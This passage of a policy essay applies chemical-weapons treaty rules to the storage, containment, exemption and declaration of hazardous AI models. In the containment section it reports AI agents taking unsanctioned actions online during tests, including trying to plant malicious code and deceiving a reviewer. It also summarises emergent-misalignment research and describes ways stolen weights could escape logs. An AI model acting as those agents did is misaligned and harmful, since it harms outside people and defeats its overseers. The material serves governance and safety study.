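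Companies already use looser caps on outgoing traffic. In May 2025, Anthropic described limiting this traffic so that its systems can detect and block a transfer as large as a set of model weights. The company expected to lower the limits over time, until a thief would struggle to copy the weights out before somebody noticed. The institute can start with a strict cap because it has no customers to serve.

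A cap cannot stop someone from carrying the stripped model out on a pocket-sized drive, so the site also needs searches at the door and a ban on personal devices. A cap cannot keep know-how inside either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways outsiders might obtain a developer's technical knowledge.

### How secure the site should be

RAND grades the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop and includes the measures of the levels below it.

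| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals trying their luck | Weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software that makes copying weights difficult; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output; four independent layers |
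| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard* is meant to enable companies to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. It is designed to defend against a state operation with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

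It is hard to say how far AI companies have got with security. *Security*, a talk by the *SL5 Standard*'s lead author, said that developers' current security levels were not public and that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops. If that is true of a hazardous model, a state has little idea where the copies are, let alone how well its companies protect them.

Anthropic has published more specific information about its ASL-3 standard, a set of protections that it applies to its most capable models. The standard is meant to secure model weights against non-state attackers, which is closest to SL3 in RAND's terms. Its measures include limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people authorise certain actions. Anthropic doesn't promise a specific level of success against future attackers.

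According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October, it had prototyped its main research work under extreme security and tested how much the restrictions slowed its staff, but it had not put comparable effort into physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. This work was still well short of a finished SL5 site.

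Developers also have a commercial reason to hold back on security, since a company that pays for expensive protections while its rivals don't may fall behind. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's scaling policy recommends SL4 for the industry. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. An agreement that applied the same rule to every developer would remove much of that objection.

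The institute should be able to reach a high security level more easily than a company. The main technical difficulty RAND identifies with SL5 is protecting a model that also has to serve customers online, and the institute's models have no customers. As a government body, the institute can also use official security clearances, whereas Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting is good enough. A reasonable permit would require SL4 for the stripped model, plus the isolated network of SL5. SL3 should be enough for the small misaligned variants.

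### One site, several sites or remote access

A state could designate one national site for all hazardous models, license several sites, or keep the models at one site and let researchers use them remotely.

A single national site is the option closest to Part VI and the easiest to inspect. But companies hold most frontier models, and their ordinary work includes making hazardous versions of them, such as Anthropic's "helpful-only" version. Anthropic told Axios that it also trains and tests exploratory models it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). If the law allowed such models only at a national site, the companies would have to do part of their development there.

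They could instead send a copy to the national site. But the company would probably keep its own, so the model could then be stolen from two places instead of one.

Keeping all the models at one site also changes what a thief can get. Suppose five companies each have one stripped model, and each site has a 1% chance of a theft each year. If the models stay at five sites, the chance of at least one theft is about 4.9%, but a thief would almost certainly get only one model. Moving them to a single site lowers the chance to 1%, but the thief might take all five. The expected loss would then be the same, 0.05 models a year. A single site is therefore worth having only if it is better protected than the companies' own sites, or if losing one model is almost as bad as losing five. The second may well be true when the models have similar abilities.

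Several licensed sites would fit the industry better. The state could allow each developer one designated facility for hazardous versions of its own unpublished models, and keep a public facility for everyone else. The United States would then have seven sites, one for each of the six companies that signed the White House accord and one public. Inspectors could probably manage that many, since it is a quarter of the number of declared Schedule 1 facilities worldwide. Every site would need to meet the same standard, because thieves would target the weakest one.

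This arrangement would still be expensive for developers. A company that trains a model across several data centres would have to run the stages without safeguards in just one of them. Thiergart and colleagues admit that their single-facility rule might make training across distant sites infeasible, and list this as an open question. A state might have to give developers a few years to comply.

Remote access would let universities and smaller institutes work with a hazardous model while its weights stay at the designated facility. Researchers would send in questions or code and receive results. This would be enough for many capability tests. It would probably be less useful for auditors, since the team that could only prompt the model failed in the exercise by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. The facility could help by checking the auditors' code and then running it on the weights, although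 each check would take time.

Keeping the weights in one place also doesn't prevent misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms gained access to Anthropic models outside their assigned work. One of the models, Mythos Preview, was available through that route for about two weeks without filters to block dangerous biology requests. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic learned of the access from an outsider and closed the route the same day. A site that offers remote access should monitor for such use itself.

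The state should allow remote access to a stripped model only for named people in approved rooms, with a record of every request. These limits may not satisfy a cautious security adviser, because the *SL5 Standard* leaves open whether anyone can protect a long-distance link against the most capable states. Researchers who need the stripped model for sensitive work may have to travel to it, much as a state's protective work on Schedule 1 chemicals takes place at a few approved laboratories.

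Part VI also bars states from holding or making Schedule 1 chemicals outside the territory of States Parties. An AI agreement needs the same rule for data centres. Otherwise a company could keep its stripped model in a country that had not joined and let its staff at home use it over the internet.

### Rules for something that acts

Sarin can escape if a seal fails or somebody carries it out, but a model working on a task may actively try any route its connections allow, including routes its operators never considered. The site therefore has to contain the model as well as protect it from theft. RAND's levels cover only the theft or copying of weights, and the current *SL5 Standard* has no measures specific to misaligned AI, though many of its defences would help. Two disclosures from the summer of 2026 show why a site needs separate containment rules.

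The first is in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a test of hacking ability. AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into public software and to deceive the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

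Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By that count, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, or about 3%. These rates aren't reliable, because most of the actions came from one long sequence and some agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. In several runs, AISI also set up the task wrongly, which led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI also isn't sure when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

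The agents did not break out of their sandbox, the closed environment separating them from AISI's other systems, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports the same. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyberattack filters to measure what a capable attacker could do. It also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't thought the instruction necessary.

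A ban on outside connections would have prevented these actions, but a cap on outgoing data would not, because a harmful message of 10 kilobytes takes less than a tenth of a second to send at 1 Mbit/s. The site needs the cap to keep the weights from leaving, and it also needs the ban to stop the model from acting on outside systems. Results should go only to the researchers' own terminals, with no path from there to the internet.

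The review between runs might also have helped. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI discovered them through general security monitoring rather than a system built to watch the test. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but they might have done so sooner if they had read the records each day. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen, which would be better still for a hazardous model.

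Sealing the site can make test results less realistic. A real attacker has the internet, so a model that does badly without it may look safer than it is. AISI left the connection open for this reason. For most tests, the site can keep local copies of the software and reference material that the model needs. If a test can't work without a live connection, the regulator could approve one for that test, limited to named addresses and monitored by a person who can cut it off. AISI has adopted a similar principle and now requires its staff to justify internet access each time.

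In the second disclosure, on 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in a test environment run by another organisation. As in AISI's case, the models were running without cyber safeguards so that testers could evaluate them. According to Axios, Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

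AISI's setup would have broken a rule against outside connections, but Anthropic's would have complied on paper because the test was not supposed to reach the internet. The regulator therefore can't rely on the network diagram a site submits. Where possible, the site should have no physical connection that somebody could open by mistake. Before each run, staff should also try to reach outside addresses from inside the test environment, and start the run only if every attempt fails.

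The designation must also cover more than the place where the weights are stored. A model can run in one company's data centre while acting through test machines that belong to a contractor. If only the data centre were designated, the rules would not cover the contractor's machines, even though the model would reach the internet through them. Any system through which a hazardous model can act should count as part of the facility, whoever owns it, and the permit holder should be responsible for all of it.

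## Setting lighter rules for small-scale research

A university group that trains an 8-billion-parameter model to give bad advice can't afford a sealed computing site, and requiring one would add very little protection. Similarly, a medical laboratory may need only a few milligrams of a toxin, so Part VI has lighter rules for sites that make small amounts. An AI agreement needs such rules too, but "small" is harder to define for a model.

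### The 10-kilogram and 100-gram tiers

Paragraphs 10 to 12 of Part VI, as printed on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allow three kinds of production outside the single small-scale facility.

| Type of site | Production per year | Number per state | State must approve it | Declarations and routine inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective facility | Up to 10 kg | One | Yes | Yes |
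| Research, medical or pharmaceutical facility | More than 100 g, up to 10 kg | No limit | Yes | Yes |
| Research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratory | Less than 100 g | No limit | No | No |

Each amount is a total for all Schedule 1 chemicals made at the site. The limits on reaction vessels apply only to the main facility, so the annual amount is the only limit on production at the smaller sites. Their output still counts toward the country's one-tonne limit.

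A laboratory that makes exactly 100 grams fits neither of the last two rows. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013), a non-binding guide revised in 2022, says that a laboratory expecting to make 100 grams or more needs approval. The omission hardly matters for chemists, who rarely make exactly 100 grams. But AI models often come in round sizes, so a rule for models "above" and "below" 8 billion parameters could leave it unclear how to treat models of exactly that size.

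If an exempt laboratory sends any amount of a Schedule 1 chemical abroad, however dilute, both states must still notify the OPCW, normally 30 days ahead. By contrast, factories that press castor oil don't have to report anything, even though castor beans contain ricin, because the process destroys the ricin and nobody isolates it. An AI rule should likewise exempt hazardous models that are made by accident and then deleted. For example, a company that fine-tunes a customer-service model on flawed data, finds that it has become deceitful and deletes it should not have to declare it. If the company keeps the model to study it, the rule should apply.

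The 100-gram limit applies to each facility separately, which is its main weakness. Ten laboratories making 99 grams each would produce almost a kilogram without declaring any of it. This would be an impractical way to prepare for a war, since a state would need more than 10,000 such laboratories to make a tonne in a year. But if 35 milligrams of a chemical is lethal when injected, 99 grams is about 2,800 lethal doses, so even one exempt laboratory could supply a small attack.

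### Why protective work is not exempt

A site that makes Schedule 1 chemicals for protective purposes has to be approved and declared, however little it makes. Part VI doesn't give a reason, but the most likely one is that protective work resembles a weapons programme more than any other permitted work does. Its staff handle the agents that armies would use, often at military sites, and what they learn about defeating a mask is useful to an attacker. If small protective laboratories were exempt, a defence ministry could divide a weapons programme among dozens of them.

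The strictness is also a small burden, because a state can have only two sites making chemicals for protection, and no hospital is affected. The same wariness seems to be behind another rule in Part VI, which requires only the protective facility, among the smaller sites, to declare the methods it used to make each chemical.

An AI rule shouldn't copy this exclusion word for word, since a team testing a model's hacking ability could call the work either research or protection. It should instead exclude a type of model from the exemption, namely capable models stripped of their safeguards, which are the closest counterpart to sarin, however small the project. Stripped models below the capability threshold don't need an exemption because the draft rule doesn't cover them. The remaining candidates for exemption are misaligned research models, which the draft covers because of what their makers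 trained them to do, even if they are too weak to hurt anyone.

### National permits below the threshold

A laboratory with no obligations to the OPCW may still need permission from its own government. Under Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994*, as originally passed, anyone who expects to make even a gram of a Schedule 1 chemical needs a one-year permit. A site that makes none also needs a permit unless it handles no more than 100 grams a year, all for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes.

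The Australian law also covers sites that hold chemicals without making them. The tiers in Part VI concern production, so a laboratory that bought half a kilogram of mustard gas and made none would fall outside them. In Australia it would need a permit as a "consumption facility". Covering holders is even more important in an AI rule, because most people with a hazardous model may have downloaded it rather than made it.

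The Act also limits the combined output of many small sites. The minister may not grant permits if the total amount handled at all Schedule 1 sites could exceed a tonne in a year, so what the permits would allow has to be added up before anyone makes anything. A "facility" is a whole plant site, so an operator can't stay under a limit by dividing one site into several laboratories. Permit holders must keep records and report to the government, and can go to prison for up to two years if they fail to do so without a reasonable excuse.

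An AI agreement could divide the work the same way. The international body would ignore small projects, while each state would keep a simple register of them and check for single projects that had been split into several.

### Small models with harmful tendencies

Much of the research that needs an exemption concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model began suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing that humanity should be wiped out. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had picked to show the effect, but 6% of the time on 48 questions the team had fixed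 in advance.

In 2025 Turner and colleagues built model organisms to make the effect easier to study, training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and similar data. An adapter of rank 1, the smallest kind, was enough. An adapter of rank r for a grid of weights with m rows and n columns contains r × (m + n) numbers. For a grid of 5,000 by 14,000, a realistic size in a 14-billion-parameter model, a rank-1 adapter has 19,000 numbers, compared with 70 million in the grid itself, and takes up 38 kilobytes.

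*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect with a rank-1 adapter on a 14-billion-parameter model. The model seemed to recover after 40 examples of good advice, but most of this recovery disappeared when the good answers were as short as the bad ones. A holder therefore shouldn't be able to take a model off the register by retraining it briefly and showing that it now behaves well.

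The widest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained adapters for eight open-weight models on 13 sets of bad data, then measured eight kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and discrimination. Their score is the share of the possible worsening that actually happened:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

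If a model deceives people in 20% of answers before training and 40% afterwards, the shift is 0.25. The table gives the average shift for six of the models.

| Model | Parameters | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 |

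The smallest model changed slightly more than a model eight times its size. These figures come from a single training run for each combination, and other AI models judged the answers. Ministral's high score may partly reflect a loss of ability, and Qwen3.8's unusual design may have limited what an adapter could change.

Schreiber and Goldstein reached a different conclusion about size. When they trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter model hardly changed. But training on reckless medical advice affected all 12 models, so the training data probably explains much of the disagreement. Neither study supports the idea that models below a certain size are sure to stay aligned.

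These models also take very little compute to make. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that training one misaligned adapter takes 20 to 75 minutes on a single accelerator. At that rate, the 104 adapters made by Domingues and colleagues would take between 35 and 130 hours. A 180-day notice rule would make them wait more than 30 times as long as the training took. They would also have to register 104 misaligned models for one academic paper, compared with the fictional institute's twelve.

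### Three ways to set the threshold

An exemption could depend on a model's parameter count, training compute or measured capability. The table compares how well each criterion works in three difficult cases.

| Difficult case | Parameter count | Training compute | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models do more at the same size | Misses it | Misses gains from better methods | Catches it |
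| Small adapter for a large base model | Catches it if the base counts | Catches it if the base's training counts | Catches it if testers load both |
| Several small projects form a large one | Misses it | Catches it if somebody adds up the runs | Catches it if somebody tests the result |

Parameter count is the easiest measure to use, since a student can usually find it on the page where the model is published. A limit of 10 billion parameters would exempt only two of the eight models in the study by Domingues and colleagues. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, none of which would be exempt. A limit of 35 billion would exempt seven of the eight models in the first study and all six in the second. Any such limit would become looser every year, though, as developers make models of the same size more capable.

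Training compute is a worse choice because fine-tuning runs fall far below the reporting threshold in the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*. A threshold low enough to cover hazardous fine-tuning runs would also cover a huge number of ordinary ones.

More compute doesn't necessarily produce a more misaligned model either. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time when they trained an adapter on one accelerator, but only 0.3% of the time when they changed all the weights, which took eight H100s. In this case, a compute threshold could have caught the better-behaved model and missed the other one. Training on bad medical advice, however, gave a rate of about 24% even when they changed all the weights.

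If the rule also counted the compute used to train the base model, every variant of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would exceed the draft's reporting line because of training that somebody else did. Training that base model takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, 72 times the reporting line.

Measured capability is the best guide to what a model could do in the wrong hands. Few university groups could afford to have every variant tested, but they may not need to. Domingues and colleagues also gave their models general tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. On average, misalignment training raised no model's score by more than 1.3 percentage points, and it lowered Ministral's by 6.7. If misalignment training doesn't make a model more capable, one test of each base model can cover all its misaligned variants, and their study would need eight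 tests instead of 104. This reasoning fails if the training also teaches a dangerous skill, which those general tests might not detect.

Small projects could combine to produce a dangerous model, even though weak models don't simply add up the way small stocks of sarin do. Several groups could each train an adapter for a different dangerous skill and then merge the adapters. They could also pass one model around, with each group adding a short training run. A rule should therefore treat partners in a project as a single holder and the combined model as a new one. It should also limit how many accelerators the partners use, because even weak models can do harm in large numbers.

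### A threshold based on the base model

The exemption could combine these ideas. A misaligned research model would need no designated facility, international declaration or routine inspection if:

1. its base model is on a national list of models that independent testers, working with the safeguards removed, found unable to give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks;
2. its training taught a harmful tendency but no dangerous skill, and the holder keeps the training data as evidence;
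3. the holder and any partners run such models on no more than 16 accelerators at once, with no way for the models to act on outside systems; and
4. the holder registers the project with the national regulator before starting and clearly labels every copy it shares.

The regulator could start the list with every published model of up to 35 billion parameters, then test the strongest ones and remove any that failed. It would add later models only after they passed a test. When the regulator removed a base model, people with variants of it would get a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to delete them or apply for a licence.

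Some base models would be too capable for the list but not capable enough for their stripped versions to need a designated facility. Misaligned variants of these models could fall into a middle tier, like the chemical sites that produce up to 10 kilograms. Their holders would need a national licence and would appear in the state's annual declaration, but wouldn't need a sealed site.

The fictional institute's twelve variants would be exempt, whether staff saved them as full copies or as adapters, as long as their 8-billion-parameter base model was on the list. The twelve accelerators that run them are within the limit of 16, and one registration would cover the whole project. The institute could then move the variants out of its sealed room and let visiting auditors practise on them more easily. Any that stayed in the room should follow the room's rules, so that inspectors didn't have to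 work out which files were exempt.

Now suppose the institute trains an adapter that gives its trillion-parameter model a tendency to sabotage. The adapter has 400 million parameters and takes up 800 megabytes. It would fall well below both the draft treaty's reporting threshold and a parameter limit that counted only the adapter. But it is useful only with a base model that is far too capable for the list, so it should have the same legal status as that model, even when it is stored alone.

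### Open research and the risk of a gap

Li and colleagues published their misaligned models for anyone to download. The draft purpose test would make this illegal, because it bars anyone from offering a hazardous model to the public. The exemption should lift that ban for variants of listed base models.

Sharing models is useful because researchers still disagree on basic questions. Earlier work suggested that different misaligned models share an internal pattern, which researchers could remove to correct their behavior. But when Li and colleagues took this pattern from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned. Other groups can check this surprising result much more easily if they have the same models.

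Even with the exemption, some open research would become harder. The two models that Schreiber and Goldstein found consistently misaligned after training on insecure code had 235 and 671 billion parameters, so the middle tier would probably cover them. A university would then need a licence to repeat the experiment. This is a real drawback because the effect may matter most in large models, but a licence would burden researchers far less than a sealed site would.

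The exemption could also let something dangerous through. Testers might underestimate a base model that later proves good at cyberattacks. Someone might pass off a misaligned adapter as an ordinary one, or register a harmless project to hide work on dangerous skills. A cautious regulator could argue that nobody knows which small model will be dangerous next year, so every misaligned model should need a licence.

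A criminal gains little from a misaligned version of a weak model when the ordinary version is already free to download. Requiring a licence for every variant would also be almost impossible to enforce, because anyone with a single suitable accelerator can make one in about an hour. Honest researchers would apply and wait, while others would carry on without telling anyone. Researchers are more likely to fill in a short registration form, which gives the regulator a name, a base model and a reason to ask questions if the project grows.

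## Writing the declaration duties

A designated facility should have to report far more than a university group that registers a small misaligned model. Part VI sets out a yearly reporting cycle for declared facilities, and most of the information it requires has a workable equivalent for AI. But the simple arithmetic that lets anyone check a chemical declaration doesn't work for model files.

### The declaration year

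The Convention text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site requires a state with a single small-scale facility to file two declarations for each calendar year. The state must declare its planned activities at least 90 days before the year begins and report its actual activities no later than 90 days after the year ends. For 2026, the deadlines are 2 October 2025 and 31 March 2027. The state must also make an initial declaration and give 180 days' notice of changes to the facility.

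| Information | Plan for the coming year | Report on the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Name, structure and registry number of each chemical | Yes | Yes |
| Production method | No | Yes |
| Listed precursors used, with quantities | No | Yes |
| Quantity produced | Expected | Actual |
| Quantity consumed, and why | No | Yes |
| Quantity received from or shipped to other sites in the state | No | Yes, with recipient and purpose |
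| Largest quantity stored at any time | No | Yes |
| Quantity stored at the end of the year | No | Yes |
| Changes to the facility | Expected | Actual |

The plan must also give the purpose of any production. The largest quantity stored matters because the one-tonne limit applies every day. Without that figure, a state could hold 1.4 tonnes in June, use half a tonne by December and report a lawful closing stock.

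A government can report only what its laboratories tell it, so it needs matching domestic rules. Canadian regulations published by Justice Canada contain almost the same list. They also cover imports and exports, including the other country involved, the purpose and the date.

Laboratories often can't predict which chemicals they will need, but the Convention has no specific rule for Schedule 1 work that a state decides on after filing its yearly plan. According to the OPCW's handbook, some states amend their plans and many don't. Inspectors may then find a chemical that isn't in the plan or in any report yet. They record it as an "undeclared Schedule 1 chemical" even if the state has done nothing wrong. An AI rule should require the holder to amend the plan when the intended work changes.

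The yearly reporting cycle is also slow. If a facility makes an unplanned chemical in early January, the state may not have to report it for almost 15 months. That is more than five times the 84 days between Anthropic's June and September releases. An AI agreement could keep the yearly declaration and add a short summary every 90 days.

### Transfers and the saxitoxin exception

A state may send a Schedule 1 chemical only to another State Party, and only for one of the four permitted purposes. Both states must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third state. Each state must also declare its transfers for the year within 90 days of the year's end.

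The 30-day notice soon delayed supplies of saxitoxin needed for food safety testing. Saxitoxin builds up in shellfish during plankton blooms known as red tides, and by 1998 more than 30 countries were testing shellfish for this family of poisons. Official laboratories tested samples on mice and needed a little pure saxitoxin to calibrate the test. One supplier shipped it in units of 360 micrograms. The OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) reports that deliveries had once taken days but could now take six or eight weeks, although nobody could predict when a red tide would come. Some research, including work on antidotes, had stopped because most countries could no longer get the radioactive saxitoxin it required.

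Thirteen scientists at the seminar signed a statement that the notice period put lives at risk. They proposed easier transfers for amounts below 5 milligrams, enough for 13 of that supplier's units. States Parties then changed the treaty so that they can give notice as late as the time of the transfer for medical or diagnostic transfers of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin. According to the OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000), the change entered into force on 31 October 1999, two and a half years after the Convention.

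The exception covers only one chemical. It removes the waiting period but still requires notice, so the OPCW learns of every transfer. An AI agreement should include a similar provision for urgent work from the start, because researchers may not be able to wait two and a half years for an amendment.

### How well states comply

Twenty-four states have declared Schedule 1 facilities, and 21 of them filed their plans for 2026 on time, according to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025). The other three filed late but before 2026 began. Finland was 11 days late, Serbia 26 and Belgium 34, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

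According to the same document, 21 of the 24 states had submitted their reports on past activities for 2025 by the deadline of 31 March 2026. Iran, Serbia and Singapore had not, though Singapore had told the OPCW that it expected difficulties. A year earlier, 21 had also reported on time, while Belgium was one day late, Singapore four days and Serbia 113.

States with Schedule 1 facilities report on time somewhat more often than others. About three in four of all the states that had reported on 2024 under any of the Convention's regimes by March 2026 had met the deadline.

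States also report Schedule 1 transfers consistently. The OPCW counted 29 transfers for 2023. Both sides had notified and declared 28 of them, and only the recipient had reported the other. But for Schedules 2 and 3, the two sides' reports disagreed for 567 (70%) of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold.

In a chapter for the World Trade Organization, two OPCW officials list several innocent causes of such mismatches. States treat mixtures differently and have disagreed about what counts as an import. A shipment may leave in December and arrive in January, and clerks confuse units of weight. Reports are easier to match when transfers are few and all must be reported, however small, which is a good reason to limit AI transfer notices to stripped models. If states had to report every small adapter that crossed a border, their records would probably look more like those for Schedules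 2 and 3.

Even a perfect match between two states' declarations shows only that they agree about the transfers they reported. If both omitted a transfer, their declarations would still match.

### The stock equation

The OPCW's handbook gives a simple test for a facility's figures:

closing stock = (opening stock + production + receipts) − (consumption + shipments)

The opening stock is last year's closing stock, so a state can't choose a new starting figure each year. Suppose a facility begins the year with 600 grams of mustard gas. It makes 250 grams, receives 50, consumes 310 and ships 40. It should have 550 grams left. If an inspector finds only 500 grams, someone has to explain the missing 50.

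The declared precursors provide a second check on declared production. If a given amount of precursor can yield at most 8 kilograms of an agent and the facility declares only 5, it may have had a poor yield or be hiding some of the product. A state that wants to cheat therefore has to falsify several figures so that they agree with one another and with the actual stock.

The equation is less useful for small amounts. States declare these stocks to three significant figures, so a facility with several hundred kilograms of agent reports to the nearest kilogram. Rounding could hide half a kilogram, which is more than 14,000 lethal doses at 35 milligrams each.

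### Why files don't balance

The fictional institute could fill in the same form for its stripped model. Suppose it keeps three copies, counting backups, and replaces one backup every week.

| Entry | Mustard gas | Stripped model |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 600 g | 3 copies |
| Produced | 250 g | 52 copies |
| Received | 50 g | 0 |
| Consumed or deleted | 310 g | 52 copies deleted |
| Shipped | 40 g | 0 |
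| Closing stock by the equation | 550 g | 3 copies |
| Closing stock after a secret theft | 500 g, if the thief took 50 g | 3 copies, if the thief made one |

The institute's figures balance, but they would also balance if someone had stolen the model. A thief who copies the file adds one copy to production and one to shipments. Neither is recorded, and the two cancel out. An inspector who finds three copies on the institute's disks therefore learns almost nothing about copies elsewhere.

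The precursor check fails too, because copying uses up no ingredients, and running the model leaves the stock unchanged.

Accelerator time behaves more like a chemical, because a chip that is fully occupied with one job can't do another. For the sealed room, the institute could report:

total accelerator hours = hours with a hazardous model loaded + hours on other work + idle hours + hours out of service

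The 16 accelerators for the stripped model have a combined 140,160 chip-hours a year (16 × 8,760). If the institute reports 48,000 chip-hours with the model loaded and reports no other work, but the chips' power records show 60,000 busy chip-hours, it has to explain the other 12,000. This check would reveal secret use inside the room, but not a stolen copy running on rented chips.

### A tamper-evident log

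Since the closing stock reveals so little, an AI agreement has to rely on a record of events. The institute's systems should automatically log each time somebody:

- creates a hazardous model or copies one to another device;
- prepares a key that lets an accelerator decrypt it;
- loads it, unloads it or changes its filters; or
- deletes it or destroys its keys.

Each entry would give the time, the model, the device, the people responsible and the purpose.

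An ordinary log is easy to edit afterwards. To prevent this, software can link the entries with a cryptographic hash, a kind of checksum for which nobody has a practical way to make two different inputs give the same result. The software calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

hash of entry 41 = H(entry 41, hash of entry 40)

H is the hash function. If somebody later changes entry 40, its hash changes, and so do the hashes of every entry after it.

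An administrator could still alter entry 40 and recalculate all the later hashes. The institute should therefore send its latest hash to the regulator every day. The hash is 32 bytes long if the institute uses SHA-256, a common hash function, and the regulator can't work out the log's contents from it. If the regulator later reads the log, it can recalculate the hashes and compare them with the ones it received. The administrator could therefore rewrite only the entries made since the last report without being detected.

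The OPCW already asks states for a checksum with each electronic data file they submit on a disc or USB stick. Its handbook specifies MD5, but researchers have been able to produce two different files with the same MD5 checksum since 2004. MD5 is good enough to detect a damaged file, but it shouldn't be used to protect a log against deliberate fraud.

A log of this kind shows what the system recorded and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the system recorded everything. Someone with physical access could start a server from a different disk, copy the weights and restart it normally. The log might show an interruption, but it would contain no entry for the copying and no broken hash. Numbering the entries wouldn't help, because an event that was never recorded leaves no gap in the numbers.

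A deletion entry likewise shows only that somebody gave the command. Destroying the keys is more reliable, at least for encrypted copies.

Chemical declarations can leave things out too. An OPCW team spent years questioning Syria about gaps and inconsistencies in its declaration of its chemical weapons programme. Syria amended the declaration 20 times and added a production facility, four research and development facilities and activities with six more chemical warfare agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised were still open. But an unrecorded copy of a model is easier to hide than a production facility with its building, equipment and staff, because the copy can be kept on a pocket-sized storage device.

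The institute can make omissions harder by tying the log to the keys needed to run the stripped model. If the model has never existed unencrypted outside the sealed room, each accelerator that runs it needs a key from the tamper-resistant device. That device can be set to write the log entry before it prepares the key. Automatic logging by the storage system is weaker because an administrator may be able to switch it off.

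Requiring a log is useful even if only honest institutes keep it. Without one, an institute found with an extra copy can claim that it is an old backup. If the law requires an entry for every copy, having an unlogged one is itself a violation, and the regulator doesn't have to prove what the institute meant to do with it.

### A sample declaration

Suppose the institute keeps its twelve misaligned variants in the sealed room, so the room's rules apply to them even though small-scale research is otherwise exempt. During the year, staff train two new variants and delete two whose faults every auditor knows. They also run the stripped model 125 times, for 24 hours each, on all 16 accelerators, which uses 125 × 24 × 16 = 48,000 accelerator hours.

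The last column uses the OPCW's confidentiality grades, which rise from restricted to protected to highly protected.

| Field | Entry | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Facility | Code AI-01 | Unclassified |
| Hazardous models | 13 at the start, 2 added, 2 deleted, 13 at the end | Restricted |
| Stripped model | Register number S1, with a hash of its weights | Protected |
| Base model and method | Name of the base model; refusals removed by fine-tuning | Highly protected |
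| Purpose | Measuring cyberattack ability, with the biology filter on | Restricted |
| Hours, stripped model | 48,000 loaded, 90,160 idle, 2,000 out of service | Restricted |
| Hours, variants | 30,000 loaded, 75,120 idle | Restricted |
| Most accelerators loaded at once | 16 for the stripped model, 9 for the variants | Restricted |
| People | 4 who can release keys; 17 who queried the stripped model | Protected |
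| Transfers | None | Restricted |
| Data sent out of the room | 61 GB of the 250 GB allowance | Protected |
| Changes to the site | Two accelerators replaced with the same type | Protected |
| Log | 1,914 entries, with the final hash | Restricted |

Most of these entries adapt entries on the chemical form. The base model replaces the precursors, and the peak number of accelerators the largest stock. The declaration leaves out the number of encrypted backups because the keys limit how many copies anyone can use.

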